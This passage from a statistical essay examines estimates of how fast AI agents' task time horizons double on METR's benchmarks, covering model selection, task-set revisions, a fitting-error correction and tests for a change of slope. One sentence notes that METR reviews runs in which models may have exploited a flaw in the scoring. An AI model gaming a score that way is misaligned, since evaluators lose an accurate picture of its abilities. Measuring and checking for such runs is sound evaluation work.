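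*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will replace purchased software with their own, applied the same idea to the doubling time itself. It estimated 129 days for frontier models released from 2023 to April 2026, with a 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. Combining the nine leave-one-out results above with a standard formula, the jackknife, gives a similar range for a different set of models, roughly 105 to 155 days. The choice among measured models therefore leaves an uncertainty of about 20% either way. The difference between 114 and 129 days is within that uncertainty, but both ranges are well short of seven months.

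### Models that METR has not measured

Resampling can only draw from models that METR has tested. METR warns readers not to treat its results as "a complete record of the most capable models". It has limited capacity, may publish an estimate long after a release, and skips some releases. It gives priority to evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, but sometimes tests a model to answer a research question or out of curiosity. METR publishes a result once the model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in.

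In early September 2026, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without measured horizons. The latest addition, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, dated from 8 May. A "record-setting model" is therefore only the best of the models METR has measured. The leave-one-out table suggests that gaps in the middle of the series matter little. Gaps at the end matter more, because the latest models have more influence on the slope and are needed to tell whether the recent rate has continued.

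Part of the delay comes from the evaluation itself, which takes at least one to two weeks. METR first tries each model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses a scaffold for it and fixes failures unrelated to its ability. It then runs the model six times on every task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. Staff check whether the model had a large enough token budget, and people review runs that may have exploited a flaw in the scoring.

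This preparation, called *elicitation*, differs between models. METR chooses between general-purpose scaffolds and the companies' own products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Some tailoring is sensible, because an unsuitable set-up would hide what a model can do. But if METR has become better at getting results from models, the trend line includes METR's progress as well as the models'. For example, if its set-up had raised the horizons of o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5 by 20% relative to the six earlier models, correcting for this would lengthen the doubling time from 125 days to 137. The measured doubling time could instead be too long if METR has had less time to learn how to use the newest models.

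### Release dates and training dates

METR dates each model by its developer's first public announcement, because companies rarely publish the exact date when they finished training a model. The trend line therefore measures how fast the public learns of new abilities, which can differ from how fast companies create them.

A constant delay between training and announcement would shift the trend line sideways without changing its slope, but a shrinking delay would make progress look faster. If companies had cut the delay by a month between GPT-4o and o3, training dates would span about twelve months instead of eleven, and the doubling time would be about 125 days rather than 114. Over the six years from GPT-2 to o3, the same change would lengthen the doubling time by less than 2%.

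### Leaving out horizons above 16 hours

METR began warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, when it added Claude Mythos Preview. Malo and colleagues followed METR's fitting rule and left out every model with a 50% horizon above 16 hours.

Removing those numbers introduces a bias, even though it is reasonable to distrust them. If two models both have a true horizon of 16 hours, and METR measures one at 12 hours and the other at 21, the rule keeps the first and drops the second. This bias is the opposite of the one from keeping only record-setters. As the true frontier moves past the limit, only new models whose horizons METR has underestimated can enter the fit, and the line starts to bend downwards. Ending the fit on a fixed date would avoid this, as would a statistical method that treats measurements above the limit as "16 hours or more".

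The rule has probably had little effect so far. The largest estimate in Malo and colleagues' data was 17.4 hours, for a model released in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours. That increase is about half a doubling in two months, close to the recent trend, so including the April model should barely move the trend line. Excluding it while keeping Opus 4.6, whose 95% interval reached 66 hours, is also rather arbitrary. More importantly, the rule ends this series in spring 2026, however many stronger models METR tests on the same tasks. Nguyen and Fithian likewise describe the plot as ending with Claude Mythos.

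### The charge that the plot is easy to game

*How to game the METR plot*, written in December 2025, argues that people were drawing large conclusions from very little data. Most frontier progress that year was in horizons of one to four hours, and METR had only 14 tasks of that length. HCAST's developers had published descriptions of their tasks, so companies could learn the topics. Many of the 14 were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning jobs, which companies train their models to do anyway. A company could lengthen its model's horizon, even unintentionally, by training on similar tasks, because one or two extra successes make a noticeable difference.

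Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows how much a few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon. According to the post, it succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take one to two hours but on none that take two to four hours, and the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training it on cybersecurity for safety reasons. If that guess is right, a company's training policy lowered one of the points on the trend line.

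The way models are selected makes this worse, because the record-setting rule favours whichever model best suits METR's tasks, which is not necessarily the most capable model in general. The post also claims that METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier, and that a steady exponential trend then "pops out almost tautologically" from the way METR fits its curves.

This last part of the criticism is weak. METR's list includes many models that were far from the frontier. The method also doesn't guarantee a steady trend. If models had stopped improving for a year, the plotted points would have leveled off. In the discussion under the post, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a crude straight line and still got exponential growth. Another commenter estimated each model's success rate using only tasks of similar length, and found wider intervals but a similar overall trend.

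The complaint about the small number of tasks is stronger, and a co-author of METR's original paper agreed in the comments that it was among the main reasons for caution. But having few tasks affects the estimates for individual models more than the slope, because all the models attempt the same tasks and share much of the error. The objection that companies train models for those tasks is harder to dismiss. If companies began to concentrate on cybersecurity and machine-learning work in 2024, horizons on METR's tasks really did grow faster, but horizons on other work may not have. Choosing different models cannot settle whether they did, because nearly all the candidates come from companies with the same incentives.

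## Estimates of the faster rate since 2024

Published estimates of the recent doubling time fell from almost five months in 2025 to 3.6 months in November 2026. Newer models are part of the reason, but over the same period METR also enlarged its task set twice and corrected an error in its method. Only the newer models are evidence about whether progress continued at the faster pace, because new tasks and methods just change the measurement of progress that had already happened.

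Adding the models released between April and November 2025 slightly lengthened the estimated doubling time on the original tasks. Switching to METR's larger task set shortened it, as did adding new models in early 2026.

### From the first paper to GPT-5

Kwa and colleagues made the first estimate, a doubling time of 143 days, from seven frontier models of 2024 and 2025 measured on TH1. They had little confidence in it. The seven record-setting models from GPT-4o to o3 give 114 days, with a rough 95% jackknife range of about 80 to 150 days. That range includes 143 days, so the two estimates are consistent, but it is wide enough to suggest that Kwa and colleagues were right to have little confidence in theirs.

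The main sign that the trend had changed was o3, released in April 2025. Kwa and colleagues found that its horizon was above the long-run trend line (p = 0.006). If the old trend still held, a model would land at least that far from the line only about six times in 1,000.

A line fitted to the eleven record-setting models before o3 predicts a horizon of 48 minutes for o3. METR measured 94 minutes, nearly double the prediction. The old trend would have reached that level about seven months later.

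There are two reasons for caution about the p-value. First, it applies to a single model, o3, which attracted attention because it did well. With ten new models to choose from, the chance that at least one would stand out that far is about 6%. Second, one high point could reflect either a steeper trend or a one-off jump. Telling them apart requires later models and formal tests on the whole series.

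GPT-5 was the first major release to help estimate the faster rate. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reviewed the evidence in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. He estimated doubling times of around 135 days within 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, which makes progress in 2025 about 50% faster than the historical rate.

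Greenblatt had thought much faster progress was plausible. AI companies were greatly expanding *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever succeeds, and he had seen a reasonable case that this would raise horizons to eight hours by August 2025. Reaching that from o1's 41 minutes in December 2024 would have required a doubling about every 69 days. GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that AI had improved somewhat faster than before, but not much faster.

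Greenblatt's figure for 2024 is 185 days, longer than the 114 days from the record-setting models, most of which came out that year, mostly because the two estimates start at different dates. From the GPT-4 version of November 2023 to o1 in December 2024, the horizon doubled about once every 174 days, which is close to Greenblatt's figure. A line through only the five record-setters released in 2024 gives 111 days, because it begins with GPT-4o in May and misses the slow months before. People use "the 2024 doubling time" for two different quantities, the growth over the calendar year and the slope through that year's models.

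Greenblatt also noticed that the data fitted a one-time bump at o3, with progress since then closer to the historical rate. Horizons grew at a rate of one doubling every 68 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, and one every 208 days between o3 and GPT-5, which is almost exactly the old trend. He expected doubling times of around 170 days over the following two years, between the recent rate and the historical one.

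### Late 2025 on the original tasks

The next two record-setting models imply very different doubling times. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, and METR put its horizon at 2 hours and 42 minutes. The doubling time from o3 to that model was about nine months, slower than the long-run trend. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 five days later, with a TH1 horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 was about four and a half months, faster than the long-run trend.

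The idea that progress had returned to normal after o3 therefore looked plausible for seven months, then became much less plausible within a week. This is a reason to be cautious about any estimate based on the last two or three models.

The estimate is steadier when the line is fitted to all the record-setters. With these two added, the series that starts with GPT-4o has eleven models over 18 months. Its doubling time is 131 days, with a jackknife range of roughly 105 to 155 days. On the same tasks, the doubling time was 114 days when the series ended with o3 and 125 days when it ended with GPT-5.

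With the models that followed o3 included, the doubling time stayed well below seven months but did not shorten further. If METR had changed nothing else, its best estimate at the end of 2025 would have been a little over four months, slightly longer than the same calculation gave in April.

### The larger task set of January 2026

METR did change the set of tasks. It wrote in a progress report that the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took human contractors eight hours or less, which left little room to measure better models. TH1.1 added longer tasks and dropped some flawed ones. HCAST grew from 97 tasks to 157, RE-Bench shrank from seven to five, and the 66 very short SWAA questions stayed.

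The update included two new estimates of the recent doubling time, about four months for models released in 2024 and 2025 and about three months for models released in 2025 alone. Many readers then began to treat the faster rate as the current one. The original paper's estimate of the faster rate was based on seven models. METR now had a larger task set and almost another year of releases, and the rate was still fast.

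But much of the apparent shortening comes from the new tasks. The clearest evidence is that the doubling time for the same nine record-setting models, from GPT-4 to o3, is almost a fifth shorter on TH1.1 than on TH1.

GPT-4's horizon fell by about a quarter, while Opus 4.5's stayed roughly the same or rose slightly, from 4 hours and 49 minutes to what Cotra describes as about five hours. These changes steepen the line from the older model to the newer one.

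It's hard to say which task set gives the better slope. TH1.1 has more tasks, especially long ones, which matter for recent models, and that is a good reason to prefer it. But the revision kept most of the old tasks and still changed the slope by a fifth, which suggests that the slope depends on the mix of tasks more than METR's published interval for TH1 might imply. Both sets also share a problem. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, and four of the five record-setters of 2024 have horizons in that range.

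The three-month figure for 2025 is somewhat doubtful because other estimates for the same year are longer. On TH1, a line through the year's six record-setting models gives 150 days, or almost five months, though the new tasks probably explain part of the difference. METR also calculated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after the original paper, which implies a doubling time of three and a half months.

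Greenblatt reached a similar estimate in 2026 in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He put the 2025 doubling time at roughly three and a half months, compared with the four and a half he had estimated in August. He lowered his estimate mainly because Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 were significantly better than he had expected, and because Opus 4.6 then exceeded his expectations again.

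### The correction of March 2026

Every new horizon up to this point contained a small error. When METR fitted a success curve to a model's results, it meant to choose the curve that made those results most likely. Instead, its program maximised

10 × (log-likelihood of the results) − β²

where β is the steepness of the curve. The second term is the penalty known as regularisation. A steep curve costs more than a shallow one, so the program chose curves that were slightly too shallow.

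The error shifted the estimates for strong and weak models in opposite directions. A strong model succeeds on most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the long end of the task set. Flattening the curve while still matching those successes moves the crossing point to longer tasks. A weak model's curve crosses 50% near the short end, and flattening it moves the crossing point to shorter tasks. Estimates for models in the middle hardly change. The error therefore made the trend line too steep.

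METR removed the penalty on 3 March 2026. According to its research note, this lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 includes this correction, so the uncorrected figure could have been as high as 15 hours.

The correction has a small effect on the doubling time. If the doubling time for the record-setting models from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 was four months before the correction, reducing only Opus 4.6's horizon by 20% would lengthen it by about three days. A reduction that grew steadily from zero for GPT-4o to 20% for Opus 4.6 would lengthen it by about eight days. Spreading the same gradual reduction over the whole period since 2019 would add about six days to a seven-month doubling time.

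Unlike the change of tasks two months earlier, this change of method raised the estimated doubling time, so it can't be the reason later estimates are shorter.

### Other choices that affect the newest models

The correction fixed a clear mistake that had a clear remedy. METR also reviewed several reasonable choices that it could have made differently, and found that most of the alternatives lower the estimated horizons of recent models.

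Of these issues, the note's author was least sure about noise in the human times. The author estimated that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Some of the tasks listed as longest are therefore probably ones whose length METR overestimated, just as the top scorers on a noisy test tend to have been lucky. This inflates the horizons of models near the top of the range. Correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, although the author could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. A cruder correction, which treats every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowers recent horizons by 10–15%.

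These percentages affect the slope much less than their size suggests. If the doubling time from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6 is 3.6 months, and the overestimate grows steadily from zero to its full size over that period, removing a 30% overestimate lengthens the doubling time to about 4.0 months. Removing a 60% overestimate lengthens it to 4.7 months. The doubling time would return to seven months only if Opus 4.6's horizon were about seven times too long relative to GPT-4o's.

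ErnestScribbler reached a similar conclusion using a different method. That reanalysis took account of failed human attempts, which raised the horizons by 28–47% but barely changed the doubling time. The horizons rose because, when many people fail a task, the times of those who succeed understate its difficulty.

### What Claude Opus 4.6 added

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On the corrected figures, the horizon rose from about five hours to about twelve, or one doubling every two months. If Opus 4.6 is added to the eleven record-setters on TH1 and assigned 2.4 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, the estimated doubling time falls from 131 days to 121. Opus 4.6 is the first new record-setter since o3 to clearly shorten the estimate.

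It is uncertain how much adding Opus 4.6 shortened the estimated doubling time, because the 95% interval for the model's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. A horizon of 66 hours would give a doubling time of about 102 days. With a horizon of 5.3 hours, the estimate would be about 134 days, so adding the model would not have shortened it at all.

Opus 4.6's estimated horizon depends heavily on a handful of tasks. About 15% of the TH1.1 tasks are public, and when METR left those out, the model's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Leaving them out changes the horizon of most models by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6's drop came almost entirely from the RE-Bench problems. On one of these, which involves training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time.

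When METR asked, Anthropic said it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the public tasks. The RE-Bench problems involve making something run faster or score higher, and the model seems unusually good at that kind of work in general, so its successes look genuine. Even so, the estimate depends on only a few tasks. With the lower horizon, the doubling time for the twelve models would be about 129 days, and nearly all of the shortening would disappear.

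Cotra did not take the twelve-hour figure literally, because METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones and more often has to guess how long the long ones take humans. But by early March, the result had made her January forecast, a median of 24 hours by the end of 2026, seem much too conservative to her.

### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) across TH1.1 and the new task set, TH2. At that rate, task horizons grow tenfold each year, compared with about 3.4-fold at the long-run rate.

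TH1.1 alone could not have extended the estimate to much later models. None of its tasks is longer than 30 hours, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable. At 3.6 months per doubling, the leading model would have passed 16 hours about six weeks after Opus 4.6.

Combining two task sets can introduce an error that a single set doesn't have. If METR overestimates the human times for only the new, longer tasks, it also overestimates the newest models' horizons but not the older models', which makes the trend line too steep. Such a mismatch would not be surprising, since a task that takes weeks is expensive to time even once.

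A mismatch between the task sets affects a short fit more than a long one. Suppose TH2 makes the latest horizons twice as long as TH1.1 would have. Over two and a half years, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 8.3 doublings, and removing one to correct the error raises the doubling time to about 4.1 months. Over one year, it gives 3.3 doublings, and removing one raises the doubling time to about 5.1 months. Both corrected doubling times are still shorter than the earlier seven months.

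The update's title describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure", a problem that better timing would not solve. The time horizon works best for tasks that a program can score, and METR also tested the models on work that calls for judgement. In one test, according to Newsroom America's summary, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

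METR saw some improvement on evaluation design. It placed newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and those of a year earlier clearly below it. A doubling time can't be calculated from that comparison, and Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on the tasks in METR's original set. The 3.6-month doubling time is best read as the pace on long technical tasks with a clear test of success, and progress on other kinds of work may well be slower.

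### The estimates side by side

Fits that start in 2023 can roughly separate the effect of new tasks from the effect of new models. Fitting the record-setters from GPT-4 to o3 gives a doubling time of 189 days on TH1 and about 153 days on TH1.1. Malo and colleagues, who included models up to April 2026, got 129 days. About 36 days of the 60-day fall came from the change of tasks and about 24 from newer models. The split is approximate because their list of frontier models is not identical to the list of record-setters.

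The 110-day doubling time reported in November is also within Malo and colleagues' 95% interval of 102 to 154 days. It supports the view that the faster rate continued through 2026, but it is not good evidence that the rate increased further.

In the table, the rows for record-setting models are straight-line fits to METR's TH1 horizons, with jackknife intervals. The other rows are published estimates.

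| Estimate | Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 7 frontier models, 2024 to April 2025 | TH1 | 143 days (4.7 months) | – |
| Record-setting models to o3 | 7, May 2024 to April 2025 | TH1 | 114 days (3.7 months) | about 80–150 days |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Models of 2024 | TH1 | 185 days (6.1 months) | – |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Models of 2025, to GPT-5 | TH1 | 135 days (4.4 months) | – |
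| Record-setting models to Opus 4.5 | 11, May 2024 to November 2025 | TH1 | 131 days (4.3 months) | about 105–155 days |
| METR, January 2026 | Models of 2024 and 2025 | TH1.1 | about 4 months | – |
| METR, January 2026 | Models of 2025 | TH1.1 | about 3 months | – |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Models of 2025 | METR's horizons | about 3.5 months | – |
| Malo and colleagues, 2026 | Frontier models, 2023 to April 2026 | TH1.1 | 129 days (4.2 months) | 102–154 days |
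| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Public models, into 2026 | TH1.1 and TH2 | 3.6 months (110 days) | – |

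## Whether the change of slope exceeds the noise

On METR's original tasks, the doubling time is 114 days for the record-setting models from May 2024 to April 2025 and 208 days for the full list from GPT-2 to o3. Any noisy series has stretches steeper than the whole, so this gap alone doesn't show that the pace of progress changed. When Kwa and colleagues first reported the faster rate, they wrote that with so few models "it is unclear if this is noise". They called for formal tests of a slope change in 2024, including change-point analysis if the faster growth continued.

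The models released up to April 2025 are too few to rule out noise as the cause of the apparent change in slope. Adding four record-setting models from later that year makes a constant growth rate since 2019 hard to defend, but does not establish when the rate changed.

### One line against two

The simpler hypothesis is that one trend line describes every model since 2019. The alternative is that there are two lines, one before some date (the breakpoint) and one after it, each with its own level and slope. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test is whether they improve the fit by more than random scatter around a single line would usually produce.

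Kwa and colleagues found that a single exponential explained at least 96% of the variation in log horizons, and argued that a curve with more parameters would probably overfit a dozen models. For the twelve record-setters up to o3, one line explains 97.7% of the variation and two lines explain 98.8%. Both figures are high because horizons grew more than 2,000-fold and almost any rising line captures most of that growth, so a good overall fit does not show whether the change of slope exceeds the noise.

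### The margin of error on the recent slope

The seven record-setters from GPT-4o to o3 have a slope of 3.19 doublings a year. Its standard error depends on how far the models scatter around their line and how widely their release dates are spread:

standard error = s / √Σ(x − x̄)²

Here s² is the sum of the squared gaps between the models and the line, divided by the number of models minus two. The squared gaps add up to 0.308, so s is √(0.308/5), or 0.248 doublings. A typical model is therefore within about 19% of the line. Dividing s by the square root of the squared spread in dates, which is 0.829 years, gives a standard error of 0.30 doublings a year.

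With seven points and two fitted parameters, the 95% interval for the slope extends 2.57 standard errors either way, compared with 1.96 in a large sample, because the scatter itself is uncertain. The interval runs from 2.42 to 3.96 doublings a year, or a doubling time of 92 to 151 days.

The long-run figure of 208 days is well outside that interval, but the interval depends heavily on where the series starts. Adding one earlier model, the GPT-4 version of November 2023, lengthens the estimated doubling time to 147 days and widens the interval to 112–214 days, which includes the long-run figure. The calculation also treats 208 days as exact, even though the early models scatter around their own trend line.

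### A Chow test at the start of 2024

The Chow test compares the two hypotheses directly and allows for uncertainty on both sides of the break. With the break at the start of 2024, five record-setting models come before it and seven after.

1. Fit one line to all twelve models. The squared gaps add up to 3.166.
2. Fit separate lines to the two groups. The squared gaps are 1.286 for the early group, which has a doubling time of 220 days, and 0.308 for the later one. Together they come to 1.594.
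3. Divide the improvement by the two extra parameters: (3.166 − 1.594) / 2 = 0.786.
4. Divide the remaining error by its degrees of freedom, which are twelve models minus four parameters: 1.594 / 8 = 0.199.
5. Divide the first result by the second to get the test statistic, F = 3.9.

If a single line were correct, F would reach the observed value of 3.9 about 6% of the time. Rejecting a constant rate at the 5% level requires an F above 4.5, so the test narrowly fails to reject it.

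Small changes to the test change the p-value considerably. The standard version checks for a change in either the level or the slope. Nearly all the improvement in fit comes from the slope, so testing the slope alone gives a p-value of about 0.02. Both versions assume that models scatter equally around the early and late lines, but the early scatter is more than twice as large. Allowing for this difference lowers the p-value to about 0.003.

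The smallest p-value isn't the most trustworthy, because it relies on the small scatter among seven models that two companies released within eleven months. Models released close together can stay near a common line even while the whole group is above or below the long-run trend. Growth between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about as fast as in 2024 and early 2025, but it slowed after GPT-4.

The result also depends on o3. Without it, F falls from 3.9 to 1.8. If the slope had not changed, noise would produce an F at least that large about 23% of the time. In the spring of 2025, the evidence for a change of slope therefore came mostly from one model's very strong result.

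### Choosing the break after seeing the data

The threshold of 4.5 applies only to a break date chosen in advance, but people chose 2024 because the plot appeared to bend there. Searching over many dates creates more chances to find a bend in noise alone, so the best result must exceed a higher threshold.

With twelve models, seven possible break dates leave at least three models on each side. F ranges from 1.8 to 3.9 across these dates and is highest at the start of 2024, the date that looked best. The test comes closest to detecting a break there, as one would expect whether or not the break is real.

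The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate among the seven dates, which raises the threshold from 4.5 to 9.8. This is too strict, because neighbouring dates put nearly all the models in the same groups, so the seven tests aren't independent. Statistical tables for an unknown break date give a threshold of about 5.9 for a test with two parameters. An F of 3.9 is below both adjusted thresholds.

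The tables are a poor guide here, though, because they assume a long series with many observations on both sides of the break, and their standard derivation does not cover a variable that rises steadily, as release dates do. METR's data have only five models on one side, and GPT-2 alone accounts for 45% of the squared spread in dates. A dozen points are also too few to check properly whether the errors follow the normal distribution that the ordinary threshold assumes.

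Simulation can replace the tables. A researcher fits one line to the real series, creates artificial series with no break by adding randomly drawn errors to that line, and searches each for a break in the same way as the real series. The threshold is the value that the largest F exceeds in only 5% of the artificial series.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which benchmarks how well AI models design experiments, tested every possible break date and compared the result with 3,000 resampled series that had no break. Its main estimate is that the leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and every three months afterwards. The method accounts for the search over break dates and the small number of models, but the usual version assumes that the errors of different models are independent.

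### The hinged line and its critics

An analysis on LessWrong approached the question with a *piecewise* fit, in which two straight segments meet at a hinge. It used only record-setting models and let the data choose the date of the hinge. To decide whether the extra flexibility was worthwhile, it used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for a fit like this is

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

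Here n is the number of models, RSS is the sum of the squared gaps and k is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second rises with each added parameter.

On the twelve TH1 horizons up to o3, the best hinge is at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. It reduces the squared gaps from 3.166 to 1.690, which improves the first term by 7.5. The two extra parameters, the second slope and the hinge date, add a penalty of 5.0, so the hinged line scores better by about 2.5 points.

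The LessWrong author also found that the hinged line scored better, then repeated the comparison thousands of times, removing a random 20% of the points each time. The author concluded that the hinged line clearly fitted METR's data better.

A commenter with extensive experience in piecewise regression warned that the location of a hinge is often unstable, especially when the slopes on either side are similar, and expected it to vary by several months in the refits. The median hinge date across the refits was 2024.31, or late April 2024, and half the dates were between late February and early May. The 5th and 95th percentiles were 2023.00 and 2024.36, about 16 months apart.

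Nearly all of that range is on the early side. The upper end, 2024.36, is almost exactly the release date of GPT-4o, the low point from which the fast growth begins. The sharp cut-off is probably due more to the position of that one model than to how precisely the change can be dated. Each refit also kept 80% of the original points, so the dates vary less than they would with a fresh set of models.

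Another objection was that a second segment can always improve the fit, for instance by bending to meet the last point. The author replied that BIC penalises this. That answer is mostly right, but BIC's usual penalty can be too small when the hinge date is also chosen to fit the data. If the slope never changes, every hinge date describes the true trend equally well, so the search picks whichever date best fits the noise.

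Another commenter thought BIC was an arbitrary way to include prior beliefs. When the author asked for an alternative, the commenter couldn't suggest anything much better than looking at the plot. The commenter thought the rigorous method would be to start with explicit odds, such as 4 to 1 in favour of a single line, and update them based on how well each hypothesis predicts the data.

BIC roughly approximates that calculation. A difference of d points multiplies the odds by about e^(d/2). On the twelve models, the hinged line's advantage multiplies its odds by about 3.6, which turns odds of 4 to 1 for a single line into nearly even odds, and even odds into 3.6 to 1 for the hinge. On the data available in April 2025, reasonable people could disagree about the change of slope simply because they started with different expectations.

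*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar change in a different kind of data. It combines 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. The best breakpoint was in April 2024, and progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below the twofold increase the paper required to count an acceleration as detected. On the twelve TH1 horizons, the later slope is 1.92 times the earlier one. The agreement is encouraging, but the two data sets share many models, so one unusually weak or strong model could affect both.

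Epoch AI tested predictions instead of using significance thresholds. It fitted several curves to METR's TH1.1 horizons up to a cut-off date, measured each curve's error over the next six months, then moved the cut-off forward by one model and repeated the process. A single straight line from 2023 predicted less accurately than several curves that allowed growth to speed up. Extra parameters don't automatically improve a curve's score in this test, because a curve that fits noise tends to predict badly. Epoch AI describes its method for ranking the curves as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

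### Errors that the models share

A change of slope may be detectable even though the intervals around individual horizons are wide. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors were independent, they alone would scatter the models around their trend line by about half a doubling. The seven recent record-setters scatter by only a quarter of a doubling, which suggests that much of the uncertainty is common to all of them.

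The models' horizons are less certain than the slope of a line through them, because METR gives every model the same tasks. An unusually easy set of tasks raises all the measured horizons but leaves the slope roughly the same.

Changing the method can also affect the horizons much more than it affects the slope. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* (Gulyas, 2026) replaced METR's S-shaped curve with one that assumes only that success does not rise as tasks get longer. The new curve put o1-preview's horizon at 46.5 minutes, compared with METR's TH1 figure of 22. But across 18 models released from March 2023 to December 2025, it lengthened the doubling time only from 121 days to 130.

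Two slopes can differ significantly even if their confidence intervals overlap, so the difference should be compared with its own margin of error. Suppose one period has a slope of 1.7 doublings a year and another has a slope of 2.4, each with a 95% margin of error of 0.4. The intervals, 1.3–2.1 and 2.0–2.8, overlap slightly. But if the errors are independent, they partly offset each other, and the margin of error on the difference is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57, which is less than the 0.8 needed for the intervals not to overlap. The difference of 0.7 is larger than 0.57, so the slopes differ at the 95% level.

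Shared errors change the calculation again. In general,

variance of the difference = variance of slope 1 + variance of slope 2 − 2 × covariance

If an odd mix of tasks makes both slopes too steep, their covariance is positive and the difference between them is more certain than either slope. METR's bootstrap could measure the uncertainty in that difference by drawing a new set of tasks in each round, fitting both lines to the resulting horizons and recording the difference between their slopes. Comparing the published interval of 166 to 240 days with a separate interval for recent models cannot measure it, because separate intervals leave out the covariance.

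Shared errors can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. An error that affects only models of similar ability moves neighbouring points together, but the Chow test treats those points as independent. This is a particular risk for models around the supposed break, because most of their horizons are in the 2-to-30-minute range that Nguyen and Fithian found troublesome.

TH1.1 is not a fresh test of a pattern found on TH1, although *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post about the January 2026 update, described it as confirming a speed-up that had been "pretty speculative" when it depended on six data points. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that the two public data releases have 155 tasks in common, out of 170 in TH1 and 228 in TH1.1, so the new release is a weak check on whether the original tasks were unusual. It is a good check on luck in individual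 runs, because the releases share only 1,707 runs, about 7% of those in TH1.1.

### What the later models add

New models are better evidence than new measurements of old models. Four more record-setting models have TH1 horizons: Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5. Including them gives sixteen models, eleven of them released after the start of 2024. The table shows the Chow test's F statistic at different break dates, with and without these four models.

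| Break placed just before | 12 models, to April 2025 | 16 models, to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Mar 2023 | 3.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4 (November version), Nov 2023 | 1.8 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 3.9 | 8.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Jun 2024 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| o1-preview, Sep 2024 | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), Oct 2024 | 3.2 | 8.4 |
| o1, Dec 2024 | 2.7 | 7.7 |

With the break fixed at the start of 2024, the longer series raises F from 3.9 to 8.9 and lowers the p-value from 0.06 to about 0.004. The longer series has eleven possible break dates, including four in 2025 that the table leaves out. A Bonferroni correction for all eleven, which is overly strict, sets the threshold at 8.7. The best date, just before Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gives an F of 9.2, so the longer series narrowly passes.

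The evidence for a change of slope became stronger even though the later models lengthened the recent doubling time from 114 days to 131, closer to the old rate. This is because the longer series gives a more precise estimate of the recent slope, cutting its standard error from 0.30 to 0.17 doublings a year. The interval for the doubling time is now 115 to 153 days.

Using sixteen models instead of twelve considerably increases the test's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting a real change. With twelve models and a known break date, a test of the slope alone has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the doubling time from 220 days to about 107. With sixteen, it has the same chance of detecting a smaller fall, to about 148 days. The failure to find a significant change in April 2025 was weak evidence against one, because the test would often have missed a change of the size that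 the later data suggest.

The result no longer depends on o3 either. Removing it from the sixteen models lowers F only from 8.9 to 8.4, whereas removing it from the twelve cut F by more than half. The hinged line's BIC advantage also grows, from about 2.5 points to 8.8, so someone who started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of a single line would end up at roughly 20 to 1 against it.

Those odds are probably too generous, because the calculation assumes independent errors. If shared errors among neighbouring models doubled the true variance of the difference between the lines, F would fall to about 4.5. That would still exceed the threshold of 3.9 for a date chosen in advance, but not the higher threshold for a date found by searching.

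Models from 2026 extend the series, but each provides less evidence of a change in slope than its distance from the break suggests. Cotra reports a 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 that covers more than three and a half doublings, so the model could be close to the old trend or far above it. Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, which is evidence against a return to the old rate, though their estimate relies partly on new tasks.

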